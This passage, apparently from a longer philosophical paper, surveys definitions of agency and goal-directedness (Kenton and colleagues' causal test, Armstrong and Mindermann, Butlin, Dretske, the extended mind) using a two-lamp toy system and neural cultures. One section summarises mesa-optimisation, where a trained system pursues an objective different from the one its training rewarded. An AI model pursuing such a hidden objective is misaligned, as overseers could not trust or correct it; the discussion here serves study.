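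Even a sensible goal can be hard to specify. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and whether it would still want the cheese if it could only eat it later. They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness reveals only how a system relates to an observer's model. That is largely right, but the result isn't arbitrary, because observers who agree on the decision, the goal and the environment will all calculate the same MEG.

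### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identify a related ambiguity. They split an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π = p(R). The planner includes all of the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

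For example, at least three pairs fit a two-lamp composite that always matches the lamp:

| Planner | Reward for matching | Reward for not matching |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the move with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Choose the move with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Ignore the reward and match the lamp | 0 | 0 |

Simplicity is not enough to identify the right pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. They show that, in any reasonable programming language, pairs like these three are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the same policy, because a few extra instructions are enough to build them from the policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish someone who competently pursues a goal from someone who incompetently pursues its opposite.

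In the two-lamp example, the first pair also happens to be the natural interpretation. In chess, the corresponding pair would reward each move just because the player makes it, without mentioning winning. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account of a person would be much longer. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways the price the person will pay, and why this effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that inferring what people want requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which one cannot learn from behaviour alone.

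This ambiguity also affects the experiments with living neurons. In the navigation study of Zhou and colleagues, some cultures did worse than chance. Judging by behaviour alone, we could describe them as bad at finding food or good at avoiding it. The designers scored the cultures on finding food, but that doesn't establish which description is true of the cells.

### Narrowing the choice

McGregor and colleagues accept that people would rarely find it useful to explain a system by saying it believes it must do exactly what it does. Their framework provides no way to rank such an explanation below a better one, though they suspect that accounting for limited abilities would help.

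Simplicity does provide a partial ranking. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993) proposes a "unity condition", which allows us to attribute a goal only when doing so unites behaviours that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. If that rule covers everything it does to get food, there is no reason to add that it wants food. We would have reason to say it wants food if it responded to many different signals in many different ways, and these responses had nothing in common except that they tended to bring it food.

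The two-lamp system fails this condition wherever one measures it, since a two-line rule describes all its behaviour. The cultures in the navigation study, with three signals and three actions, also fail it or come close to failing. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested does much better, since describing how it got through so many different mazes would take a very long list of rules.

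However, simplicity has to be measured in some language, and the choice of language can affect the result. Orseau and colleagues point out that if observers consider every possible program, a device can contain a general program for working out what an agent would do. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description. If observers also penalise computing time, almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't count the time agents spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by giving complicated goals a lower prior probability.

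A goal attribution is more convincing if it correctly predicts behaviour in situations that the observer did not use to choose it. This counts against the attributions in the no-go theorem, which assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do for every input. "It wants the cheese" may predict what the system will do on an untried input, but "it wants to do what it does" predicts nothing about it.

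But even knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It always wants the better result, and it knows exactly how well each treatment works for its present patients. Treatment A succeeds for 60% of them and treatment B for 40%. Now the AI has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one, A now succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%. Under the other, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%. The AI's past behaviour does not reveal which model it uses, so an observer cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

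Bellot and colleagues also derive the exact conditions under which an observer can rule out a choice. Ruling one out tends to be easier when the new circumstances were common in the old environment.

Observing behaviour in new situations does not help distinguish a planner and reward from the same pair with both reversed, because the two pairs produce the same policy everywhere. Distinguishing them requires separate evidence about the planner. Tom Everitt and colleagues took this approach with language models in 2025. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Everitt's team first estimated what a model could do in controlled tasks, then compared its behaviour with the best use of those abilities. Arghal and colleagues say this work showed that goal-directedness is measurably different from performance. The method still relies on the normative assumption that the models were trying to do well when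 the researchers measured their abilities.

Observers can also intervene instead of waiting for new situations to arise. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG depends on the circumstances in which it is measured, and that a system's response to interventions might distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit. They leave this to future work. In the two-lamp example, one could reverse the scoring rule so that a move scores only when it does not match the lamp. A system in which nothing can learn would keep matching and fail every time. If the composite started to score again, one could look for the part whose rule had changed. This test is much closer to the definition proposed by Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences.

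## Agency as adaptation to changed consequences

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would probably charge a different price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

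Kenton and colleagues argue that the method of Orseau and colleagues could misclassify such a rock as an agent, because it uses only what a system actually does. Their own test also uses what the system would do if the world worked differently, which they determine with a causal model.

### Variables and mechanisms

The model has two layers of variables. Ordinary variables record what happens in one round, such as which way a mouse goes. Each has a mechanism variable, which is the rule that determines its value from its causes. For a decision, that rule is the policy.

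In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right in 90% of rounds. The mouse therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% if it chooses right, and 30% if it chooses left.

An experimenter can intervene on either layer. Moving the cheese in a single round changes an ordinary variable, and a mouse that learns only from earlier rounds cannot adapt to it. Putting the cheese on the left in 90% of all rounds changes a mechanism. The mouse can then learn this and start choosing left, which now succeeds 70% of the time. The experimenter measures its new policy by watching many rounds after learning has settled.

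The algorithm for finding agents works as follows:

1. Hold all variables fixed except two, change one of the two, and draw an arrow from it to the other if the other responds. Do this for every pair, including the mechanisms.
2. For each arrow from the mechanism of an outcome to the mechanism of a possible decision, remove the outcome's effects on anything further. If the policy still responds, the outcome matters for its own sake.
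3. Restore those effects and remove the effects of the possible decision. If the policy stops responding, it was responding because of the decision's consequences.
4. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its head a decision and the variable at its tail a utility, meaning an outcome that the decision serves. Decisions and utilities that such arrows connect belong to the same agent.

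The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as the cheese. If the mouse slipped on the ice 75% of the time, it would do better to aim left in order to end up on the right. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice. The algorithm therefore labels getting the cheese as the utility and the mouse's position as only a means to it.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the algorithm gives the right answer under five assumptions. These include that agents find an optimal policy after every change and never switch policies for no reason, and that the experimenter can replace any mechanism with any other, which nobody can do to a culture of neurons. Roman Leventov objected on the forum LessWrong that the paper did not provide a valid method for discovering agents from empirical data. A co-author replied that the paper's main value is conceptual,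 because an experiment that people could run in principle makes the question clearer even if they never run it.

### Thermostats and trained policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching the heater on when the room is cold, so by this definition the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

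They treat reinforcement learning the same way. A trained policy would usually be different only if engineers had trained it in a different environment. The training process is therefore an agent, but the policy it produces is generally not an agent once its parameters are frozen.

### Reversing the two-lamp score

Suppose the two-lamp composite has scored on every round by matching the lamp, and an experimenter then changes the scoring so that only mismatches count. Assume that any part that can learn will find a successful rule if the other part stays the same.

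| What can learn | What happens after the reversal | Score per round | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The composite keeps matching the lamp | 0 | None |
| Readout only | It moves right after response 1 and left after response 2 | 1 | The move |
| Substrate only | It gives response 2 for the left lamp and response 1 for the right | 1 | The response |
| Both | One part flips, or both do | 1 if one flips, 0 if both do | Both the move and the response |

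If only the readout can learn, the agent is the readout together with the algorithm that trains it. The substrate responds differently to each lamp, but its rule does not depend on the score, so it belongs to the environment. If only the substrate can learn, the substrate is the agent, and the readout only determines what the substrate's responses lead to, as the ice does for the mouse.

In a real culture, a change after the reversal would not be enough to show this. Suppose the readout is stuck moving left. Reward then always follows the left lamp under the original rule and the right lamp under the new one. Cells that merely associate a lamp with the stimulation that follows it might change their responses after the reversal, even though these responses can't affect the score. The third step of the algorithm rules out this case. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery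 and Stich, 1989) explains a similar distinction in psychology. The reward depends on what the animal does in operant conditioning but not in classical conditioning, as when Pavlov's dogs received meat powder after a bell whatever they did.

The navigation set-up of Zhou and colleagues would suit a reversal test because its encoder and decoder are frozen. Rewarding collisions would show whether the cultures learn to run into walls. Moving the creature at random would show whether the cells stop adapting to the score when their activity no longer affects it.

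If both the substrate and the readout can learn, their changes can cancel out. Suppose the substrate swaps its responses and the readout swaps its moves. The left lamp now produces response 2, and the readout turns response 2 into a move to the left, so the composite still matches the lamp.

Whether the composite recovers then depends on how the parts learn. If one learns much faster, it flips first and the misses stop, so the other doesn't change. If each part flips with probability one half after every miss, there is a one-half chance that exactly one flips, so they succeed after two attempts on average. But if both parts always flip after a miss, they never succeed again.

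In this last case, each part would pass the reversal test if the other stayed fixed, but the composite fails because its policy from lamp to move never changes. Under this definition, then, a composite of two agents is not necessarily an agent.

The algorithm gives a different answer. It holds one part fixed while testing the other, so it labels both the response and the move as decisions. Both decisions serve the same score, so it assigns them to a single agent. The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that agents respond optimally to each other. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm merges agents that share a utility, as in their example of a human and a robot that helps the human.

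### Competent systems that cannot adapt

A chess program with frozen weights may beat every human player. If the rules changed so that giving checkmate lost the game, the program would keep playing for checkmate. Kenton and colleagues' definition implies that the program was part of an agent while it was learning and stopped being an agent when training ended, even though it was at its best by then. Many people would find this hard to accept.

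In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that such a system is still an agent. Butlin defines an agent as something that performs actions, and an action as an output of the right kind of process. The process must include learning and be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system learns to produce outputs because of what they make possible later.

Butlin compares two neural networks. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures correctly, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. A deep Q-network learned to play Atari games, in which some moves earned no points but led to positions where it could earn many. Its learning algorithm credited those moves with the later points. Butlin therefore counts the Atari player as an agent, even after its engineers stop training it, but does not count AlexNet as one.

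This view makes agency depend on a system's history. Suppose engineers train another network to copy the frozen Atari player by showing it the right move for each screen. Butlin holds that the copy is not an agent, even if it makes exactly the same moves and no test of current behavior could distinguish the two systems.

Butlin and Kenton's group also disagree about systems that are still learning. Butlin thinks that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents, because their outputs don't affect their later inputs in a way that they could exploit. The two-lamp example is a bandit problem, so in his view its readout would not be an agent even while it learned. Kenton and colleagues apply their algorithm to a program that learns which option of a bandit pays best, and find an agent.

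Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "agent" for different purposes. Butlin wants to explain why a system's outputs can succeed or fail by a standard that isn't arbitrary, and past training can supply such a standard. Kenton and colleagues are concerned about systems that might pursue a goal in circumstances their designers did not foresee, so for their purpose it matters a great deal whether the system can still adapt.

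### Adapting with frozen weights

A system can adapt even if its weights or instructions never change. Suppose the readout in the two-lamp example has a permanent program with one bit of memory. After a score, it keeps its current rule for turning responses into moves, and after a miss, it switches to the opposite rule. If the substrate is fixed, this readout misses once after the reversal and then scores on every round.

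Its policy has changed if by "policy" we mean the rule that maps the present response to a move, but not if we mean the rule that maps the whole history of responses and scores to a move. Kenton and colleagues suggest thinking of mechanisms as fixed within a round. Leventov raised a related objection on LessWrong, that people and other reflective agents can change a policy because of a single event.

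A language model with frozen weights may similarly press a different button if the prompt explains that two buttons have swapped functions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the definition of Kenton and colleagues and treats adaptation as a matter of degree. On this account, a thermostat cannot adapt. Language models have "contextual" adaptation, because they adjust to the conversation without changing their parameters. Some robotic grippers go further and update their parameters after success or failure, and humans can also reconsider how they learn.

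*Agency from a causal perspective*, a later post by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, also says that adaptation comes in degrees. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may grow warmer fur over many generations. The post proposes measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. These measurements are more useful than a yes-or-no verdict for a language model, which might adapt at once to instructions about swapped buttons but not to a change that it isn't told about and can't observe.

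### Agents that no longer exist

If the process that created a system counts as part of the agent, part of the agent may no longer exist. A thermostat's designers may be dead, but it is still true that they would have built it differently for a different heater. Likewise, the search program in the navigation study of Zhou and colleagues would have selected other encoder settings if the score had been based on something else.

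Whether a system would adapt if its actions had different consequences from now on is a separate question from whether it would have turned out differently if those consequences had been different while it was being made. If an algorithm trained the two-lamp readout and engineers then froze it, the readout would not adapt now, but it would have turned out differently if its actions had had different consequences during training. If a programmer had instead chosen the readout's rule by tossing a coin, the answer to both questions would be no, as it is for the rock.

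On LessWrong, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. One of the paper's authors answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The author distinguished such cases from "proper agents", which are agents in their own right. Humans qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but an ant defending its queen probably falls slightly short.

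Kenton and colleagues accept that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but reply that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from what created them. This convincingly explains where a thermostat's goal comes from. It is less helpful for predicting what a system will do next, because the engineer who built it may no longer be alive to rewire it. Biehl and Virgo, by contrast, leave the creation process out.

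### Dretske on learning and meaning

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave another account of how a system's history matters. He distinguished triggering causes, which set off a process, from structuring causes, which explain why that process leads to one result and not another. In his example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor to move, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

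Lockery and Stich illustrate the difference with a garage door that opens when the house gets warm. The heat bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. This triggering explanation doesn't explain why someone connected the thermostat to the garage door rather than the air conditioner. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather.

Dretske thought that learning could provide a structuring explanation without relying on a designer's wishes. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. Some state in the rat's brain reliably occurs with the light, so in Dretske's terms it indicates the light. At first this state does not make the rat press the lever, but during training it comes to do so because it indicates the light. According to Dretske, the state then has the function of indicating the light, so it represents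 the light and amounts to a simple belief.

When only the readout in the two-lamp example can learn, this process is spread over two parts. Response 1 indicates the left lamp from the start, and training connects it to a move to the left for that reason. On Dretske's account, response 1 then represents the left lamp, so a state of the substrate has acquired a meaning although the substrate has not changed. The learned connection is in the readout and the state with the meaning is in the substrate, so the composite is the smallest system that contains both. If the experimenter reverses the scoring and retrains the readout, response 1 still represents the left lamp but leads to a move to the right.

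A substrate's states can easily acquire this sort of meaning. The ripples in Fernando and Sojakka's water tank would have come to represent the word "zero" once the experimenters trained the perceptron to use them. If engineers train several readouts on the same states, one state may represent several things. Someone who examined only the substrate could find out what its states indicate, but not which of those things they represent.

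What makes the connection also matters. An engineer connects the metal strip in a thermostat to a heater because the strip indicates the temperature, but this explanation depends on the engineer's beliefs and goals. A reservoir computer is fairly close to this case if its engineer chooses the desired outputs and fits the weights by regression. A readout that learns its rule from rewards is more like the rat.

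According to Butlin, Dennett objected that Dretske gave no clear reason why learning should count when evolution and design do not. One answer is that counting them would make plants and thermostats agents, but Butlin finds this unsatisfying. Butlin also points out that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions, since it learned to give the label "panda" when an internal pattern indicated a panda. Butlin therefore also requires agents to be sensitive to instrumental value. Lockery and Stich have a different reservation, which is that they think Dretske's notion of representation is useful for studying animals but a poor model of human thought.

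### Optimised systems and optimisers

A training process that searches for a high-scoring policy can produce a system that does no searching itself. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in because people optimised its shape, but the cap itself is not an optimiser. When training produces a system that is itself an optimiser, they call the training process the base optimiser and the trained system a mesa-optimiser.

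Being an optimiser in this sense is different from being able to adapt. Four simple readouts for the two-lamp example show every combination, if the substrate stays fixed:

| Readout | Compares possible moves before acting? | Recovers after the scoring is reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed rule | No | No |
| Looks up the expected score of each move in a fixed table and picks the higher | Yes | No |
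| Switches to the opposite rule after each miss | No | Yes |
| Looks up expected scores in a table that it updates from experience | Yes | Yes |

The readout with the fixed table is a small optimiser, since it compares only two moves. After the reversal it keeps choosing the move that used to score, so Kenton and colleagues would not count it as an agent without the process that created it. Butlin likewise argues that planning is not enough for agency if a programmer supplied the model of the environment, because such a system has not learned. The readout that switches after each miss passes the reversal test, but it is not an optimiser in Hubinger's sense because it does not compare moves.

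If a trained system is an optimiser, its objective may differ from the one its training rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who pursue many other things. Kenton and colleagues' algorithm, applied to a system together with its training, would identify the training reward as the goal. To find out what the trained system itself pursues, researchers would have to stop the training, change the consequences of the system's actions in a way it can notice, and see which outcomes it still tries to bring about.

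## Where to draw the agent's boundary

Before reversing the scoring to see which part adapts, an experimenter must decide where each part ends and its environment begins. When only one of the two parts, the substrate or the two-lamp readout, could learn, the other counted as its environment. Some researchers hold that a genuine agent draws its own boundary, while others think an observer always has to choose it.

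### Agents that define themselves

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), set three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its environment.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between the two.
- Normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions, since it builds its own membrane, drives its own movement and has to find food to survive. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease are not actions, because they follow no norm. A kitten is not acting when its mother warms it, because the mother does the regulating. A gas in a container has no individuality, because the container sets its limits.

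An agent can be an active source without supplying the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, but the bird's small wing movements change how the wind acts on it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore require only that an agent sometimes alter the conditions of its exchange with the environment.

"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that a system must define its own individuality. An observer can group a table, a pen and a lamp as a "workplace", but the objects themselves do nothing to form a unit. If every agent needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. The paper therefore defines an individual as a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other and would run down if isolated. To be an agent, the network must also regulate its exchange with the environment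 in a way that helps to sustain it. Metabolism is the paper's main example, but it allows for others, such as social habits.

Because of the regress, being marked off by an observer cannot be what makes every agent an agent. People may still have to choose where to draw the boundary when they describe one.

### The argument for frame-dependence

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, add a fourth condition, adaptivity, and argue as follows:

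1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal.
2. Whether a system has a given boundary depends on where an observer draws it.
3. Whether it is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer uses.
4. Whether it has a goal depends on what the observer counts as meaningful pursuit of one.
5. Whether it adapts depends on which changes in behaviour the observer counts.
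6. The system does not dictate these choices, which together make up a "reference frame", so its agency is relative to a frame.

They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person, depending on the activity. But their version of the first condition only requires a boundary, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to produce it. That stricter condition rules out most of the lines an observer could draw, but it doesn't always leave just one, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that self-sustaining networks may overlap in the same material.

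The premise about causal variables comes from Kenton and colleagues, who say that the agents their method finds depend on which variables the model includes. If a model of the two-lamp system contains only the lamp and the move, it has no outcome that the move could be chosen to achieve, so the method finds no agent. If we add the score, the method finds an agent whenever some part of the system can learn. This supports the premise, but the smaller model leaves out a relevant variable. Two models that both included everything relevant and still gave different results would be stronger evidence, and Abel and colleagues describe no such pair.

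The premise about goals relies on the fact that every behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so. Observers need a principle for excluding such goals, but they can test it by how well the remaining goals predict new behaviour.

The premise about adaptation depends partly on how "adaptation" is defined. A fixed rule that maps inputs to actions is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the rule counts. Observers who use separate terms for these two kinds of change can agree that the output changes and the rule does not.

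Even if all the premises hold, whether a system counts as an agent need not vary between frames. A system that fails one condition in every defensible frame is not an agent in any of them, and a brick is probably such a system. Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

### One learner, two guarantees

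*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) gives an example in which moving the boundary changes a mathematical guarantee but not the learner's behaviour. Situations A and B are equally common. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner's only hypothesis is that the expected reward is always 0.5.

A standard theorem limits how far a learner can fall short of the best possible result. With one action and no fitting error, it reduces to

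guaranteed reward = best possible reward − 2√E

where E is the mean squared difference between the learner's hypothesis and the true expected reward.

| | A and B reach the agent as different inputs | A and B reach the agent as the same input |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 1 in A, 0 in B | 0.5 |
| E | 0.25 | 0 |
| Guaranteed reward | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under both descriptions, the learner does the same calculations on the same data and earns 0.5 on average. The guarantee of −0.5 is true but useless, because no reward is below zero. Jiang derives a guarantee that equals 0.5 under either description. The assumptions behind this guarantee refer to situations only through the learner's own hypotheses, averaged over data that the learner could naturally encounter.

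The best policy can also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose earlier moves in a game affect the chance of winning a final lottery. We can redescribe the lottery as a choice between two buttons, where a hidden state determines which one wins. An expert who can see that state always wins, so the expert has no reason to make good earlier moves. A learner who cannot see the state would gain nothing by copying the expert's earlier moves.

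However, the average reward of a given policy is the same wherever one draws the boundary. Jiang's work therefore supports only part of Abel and colleagues' position, because while some quantities depend on the boundary, others don't, including the system's behavior and reward.

The same choice arises with neural networks. Programs that play Atari games often shrink the screen image first, and one can treat this step as part of the agent or part of the environment. Abel and colleagues note Jiang's point that the boundary can also fall between a network's layers. If a network computes h₂(h₁(x)), one can treat both layers as the agent, with input x, or only h₂, with input h₁(x), without changing the values the network computes.

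An observer can likewise treat a substrate as part of its readout's environment. In readout(substrate(encoder(world))), the boundary then falls just before the readout, and the environment consists of the world, the encoder and the substrate. If the substrate has memory, its current state is part of the environment's state. This works well for a reservoir, because training the readout never alters it. It is awkward for a network whose layers all learn together, because h₂'s environment then changes in response to h₂'s own errors.

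*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that produces actions from the history of signals exchanged, and an environment as a rule that produces observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. In the Doom project, the neurons can therefore be described as an agent that acts by firing, or as the environment of a program that acts by stimulating them. These definitions don't mention goals, so they give no reason to prefer either description.

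### The gas and the demon

The choice of boundary can also make a goal seem to appear or disappear. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) uses the example of Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but never back, so all the gas ends up on the left.

Samengo holds that a system has a goal when many different starting states lead to a few end states, so its entropy (roughly, the number of states it could be in) falls. The gas meets this condition, so an observer who ignores the demon can say that the gas "wants" to shrink. In Samengo's view, ascribing agency means "ignoring who really did the job". But the demon's memory has recorded where the molecules came from, so if the observer includes the demon, the total entropy stays constant and the system no longer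 has a goal.

The example is a good warning that an observer who leaves out the program that rewards a neural culture may credit the cells with a purpose that the program supplied. But defining agency by falling entropy has odd results. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature qualifies, and Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to ascribe agency. The demon is the obvious candidate for having the goal, yet it does not qualify because its entropy rises as its memory fills up.

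Samengo adds that observers ascribe goals when this lets them predict well with little effort. If the demon stops working on weekends, "the gas wants to shrink" starts to give wrong predictions, and a better model has to distinguish weekdays from weekends. Someone looking for the cause of this pattern would have good reason to include the demon.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about where a mind ends. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen to find out whether they fit. If a brain implant did the turning, we would call it part of the player's thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see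 no reason to treat the button differently.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything important in a notebook. Otto wants to visit a museum, looks up its address and walks to 53rd Street. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so they say that Otto believed the address before looking it up, and that the notebook is part of Otto. Their conditions are that Otto consults the notebook constantly, has easy access to it and trusts it automatically. They consider a fourth condition debatable, which is that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past.

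Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that coupling one thing to another doesn't make it part of the other. For example, the neurons that control a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. They argue that we need to know what makes a process cognitive to decide whether a notebook is part of a mind. They propose that cognition must involve states whose meaning does not come from convention, and that, on the evidence so far, such processes occur only in brains. They admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what counts as cognitive.

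Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, replies that neurons and muscles do form one neuromuscular system, and that coupling is the right guide to where a cognitive system ends, given some minimal idea of what cognition is. Piredda also points out that Adams and Aizawa do not require every part of a cognitive process to have its own meaning, so a process that includes a brain and a notebook could pass their test. In a passage quoted in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), Clark replies that it makes almost no sense to ask whether a single part, such as a pencil or a neuron, is "cognitive" by itself.

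Coupling alone includes too much in the agent, though Clark is right that a whole can have properties that its parts lack. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, uses a purely statistical rule that counts a pattern as an entity if every part of it makes every other part more probable. In a two-lamp system that always matches, learning any one of three things (that the left lamp is lit, that response 1 occurs, or that the move is to the left) raises the probability of the other two from one half to certainty, so the lamp would be part of the entity. Biehl treats entities only as candidates for agency, and notes that soap bubbles have this property too.

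The case for an extended Otto also starts from a person who already has wishes and beliefs. With a neural culture, the dispute is over whether there is any agent to extend, and it is unclear what it would mean for the cells to trust a decoder.

### Relative but not arbitrary

In the two-lamp example, the readout scores higher on the measure of goal-directedness than the composite does when the substrate makes errors, but anyone who knows how the parts work can calculate both values. Speed is similar. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train travelling at 100 km/h moves at 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is arbitrary, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other.

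Abel and colleagues have no general rule for converting between frames, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that the choice could depend on which frame is more useful for prediction or explanation. At least three other rules are possible. The boundary could go around whatever adapts, whatever sustains itself, or whichever part the goal moves with when someone swaps parts between systems.

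We can try all four on one system, the food-seeking set-up of Zhou and colleagues, which has a frozen encoder and decoder and a feedback program. We will assume that the cells learn from this feedback, which is more than the evidence establishes. None of the authors above discusses such a system, so the verdicts below are inferences from their ideas.

The **best prediction** criterion favours treating the composite of culture and decoder as the agent. We can predict where the creature will go from its goal of reaching food, without mentioning spikes. To predict the culture's firing from the same goal, we would also need to know how the decoder will use that firing. But if someone switched off the feedback program at weekends and performance then declined, good predictions would have to account for that program too, as they had to account for the demon.

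The **adaptation** criterion points to the culture as the agent, because only the culture changes during a trial. If an outside search also adjusts the encoder between trials, it points to that search too, so the answer depends on the time period considered.

**Self-maintenance** is a reason to count the living cells as agents, because each cell regulates its exchange with the surrounding fluid and would die if it stopped. But the incubator feeds the cells whatever the score, so steering the creature does nothing to keep them alive. Barandiaran and colleagues define agency relative to a particular exchange with the environment, so the cells can be agents in their metabolism without being agents in the game. They also treat a subsystem that regulates by a fixed norm as an external constraint, and the feedback program fits that description.

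If the score controlled the supply of nutrients, steering would help sustain the cells, and there would be a much stronger case for calling the culture an agent in the game. The decoder would still be outside the network, because its software would keep running if the cells died.

### Exchanging the parts

The exchange test extends a variation on the Otto example. Clark and Chalmers imagine Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto but whose notebook wrongly gives the museum's address as 51st Street. If the two exchanged notebooks, they would also exchange beliefs about the address, and each would walk to the other's street. Both would still want to see the museum, so that desire stays with the person.

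The two-lamp example shows that the test can mislead. Here, a substrate is reversed if it gives response 2 for the left lamp and response 1 for the right, and a readout is reversed if it moves right after response 1 and left after response 2.

| Substrate | Readout | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Matches the lamp |
| Reversed | Reversed | Matches the lamp |
| Ordinary | Reversed | Never matches |
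| Reversed | Ordinary | Never matches |

Two composites can both match the lamp but fail after exchanging readouts. They fail because their codes no longer fit, not because either part carried a goal of failing. An experimenter could translate between the codes, as Kim and colleagues did when they moved a readout to a new culture, but the choice of translation can determine the result. If the experimenter always relabels the responses so that response 1 stands for the left lamp, the substrates become identical, and any remaining difference in behaviour must come from the readouts.

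The test is more informative when some part can still learn, because we can then see which target the new composite returns to. For example, one culture might receive regular pulses for finding food and another for hitting walls. If they exchange decoders and each relearns its old target, the goal did not follow the decoder. When they instead exchange feedback programs, a switch by each culture to the other's target would show that the goal followed the program.

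We would expect that result if the cells learn only from feedback. A trained culture would show evidence of a goal if it again found a way to steer towards food after experimenters gave it an unfamiliar decoder and turned off the feedback but kept the odour signal.

| Rule | What it picks out in this system |
|---|---|
| Best prediction | The composite |
| Adaptation | The culture, during a trial |
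| Self-maintenance | The living cells, but only in their metabolism |
| Exchange | The feedback program, as the source of the goal |

These verdicts conflict only if "the agent" has to name one thing that satisfies every rule. A hungry rat satisfies them all. We can predict where it will go by assuming it wants food, it changes its route when the food moves, eating keeps it alive, and it still looks for food in a different maze. A dish connected to a decoder separates these features, which usually occur together in an animal.

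## Intention in brain–computer interfaces

People who use a brain–computer interface can often tell others what they are trying to do without using the decoder, for example by moving their eyes. Others can then check whether the decoder identifies the user's goal correctly. This check is important because engineers build assumptions about the goal into decoders, and some now add software that predicts what the user wants and acts on that prediction.

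### Fitting a decoder to assumed intentions

A decoder for a cursor turns neural activity into velocity. A common form, the Kalman filter, settles after a short time into a simple rule:

v(t) = A v(t−1) + K n(t)

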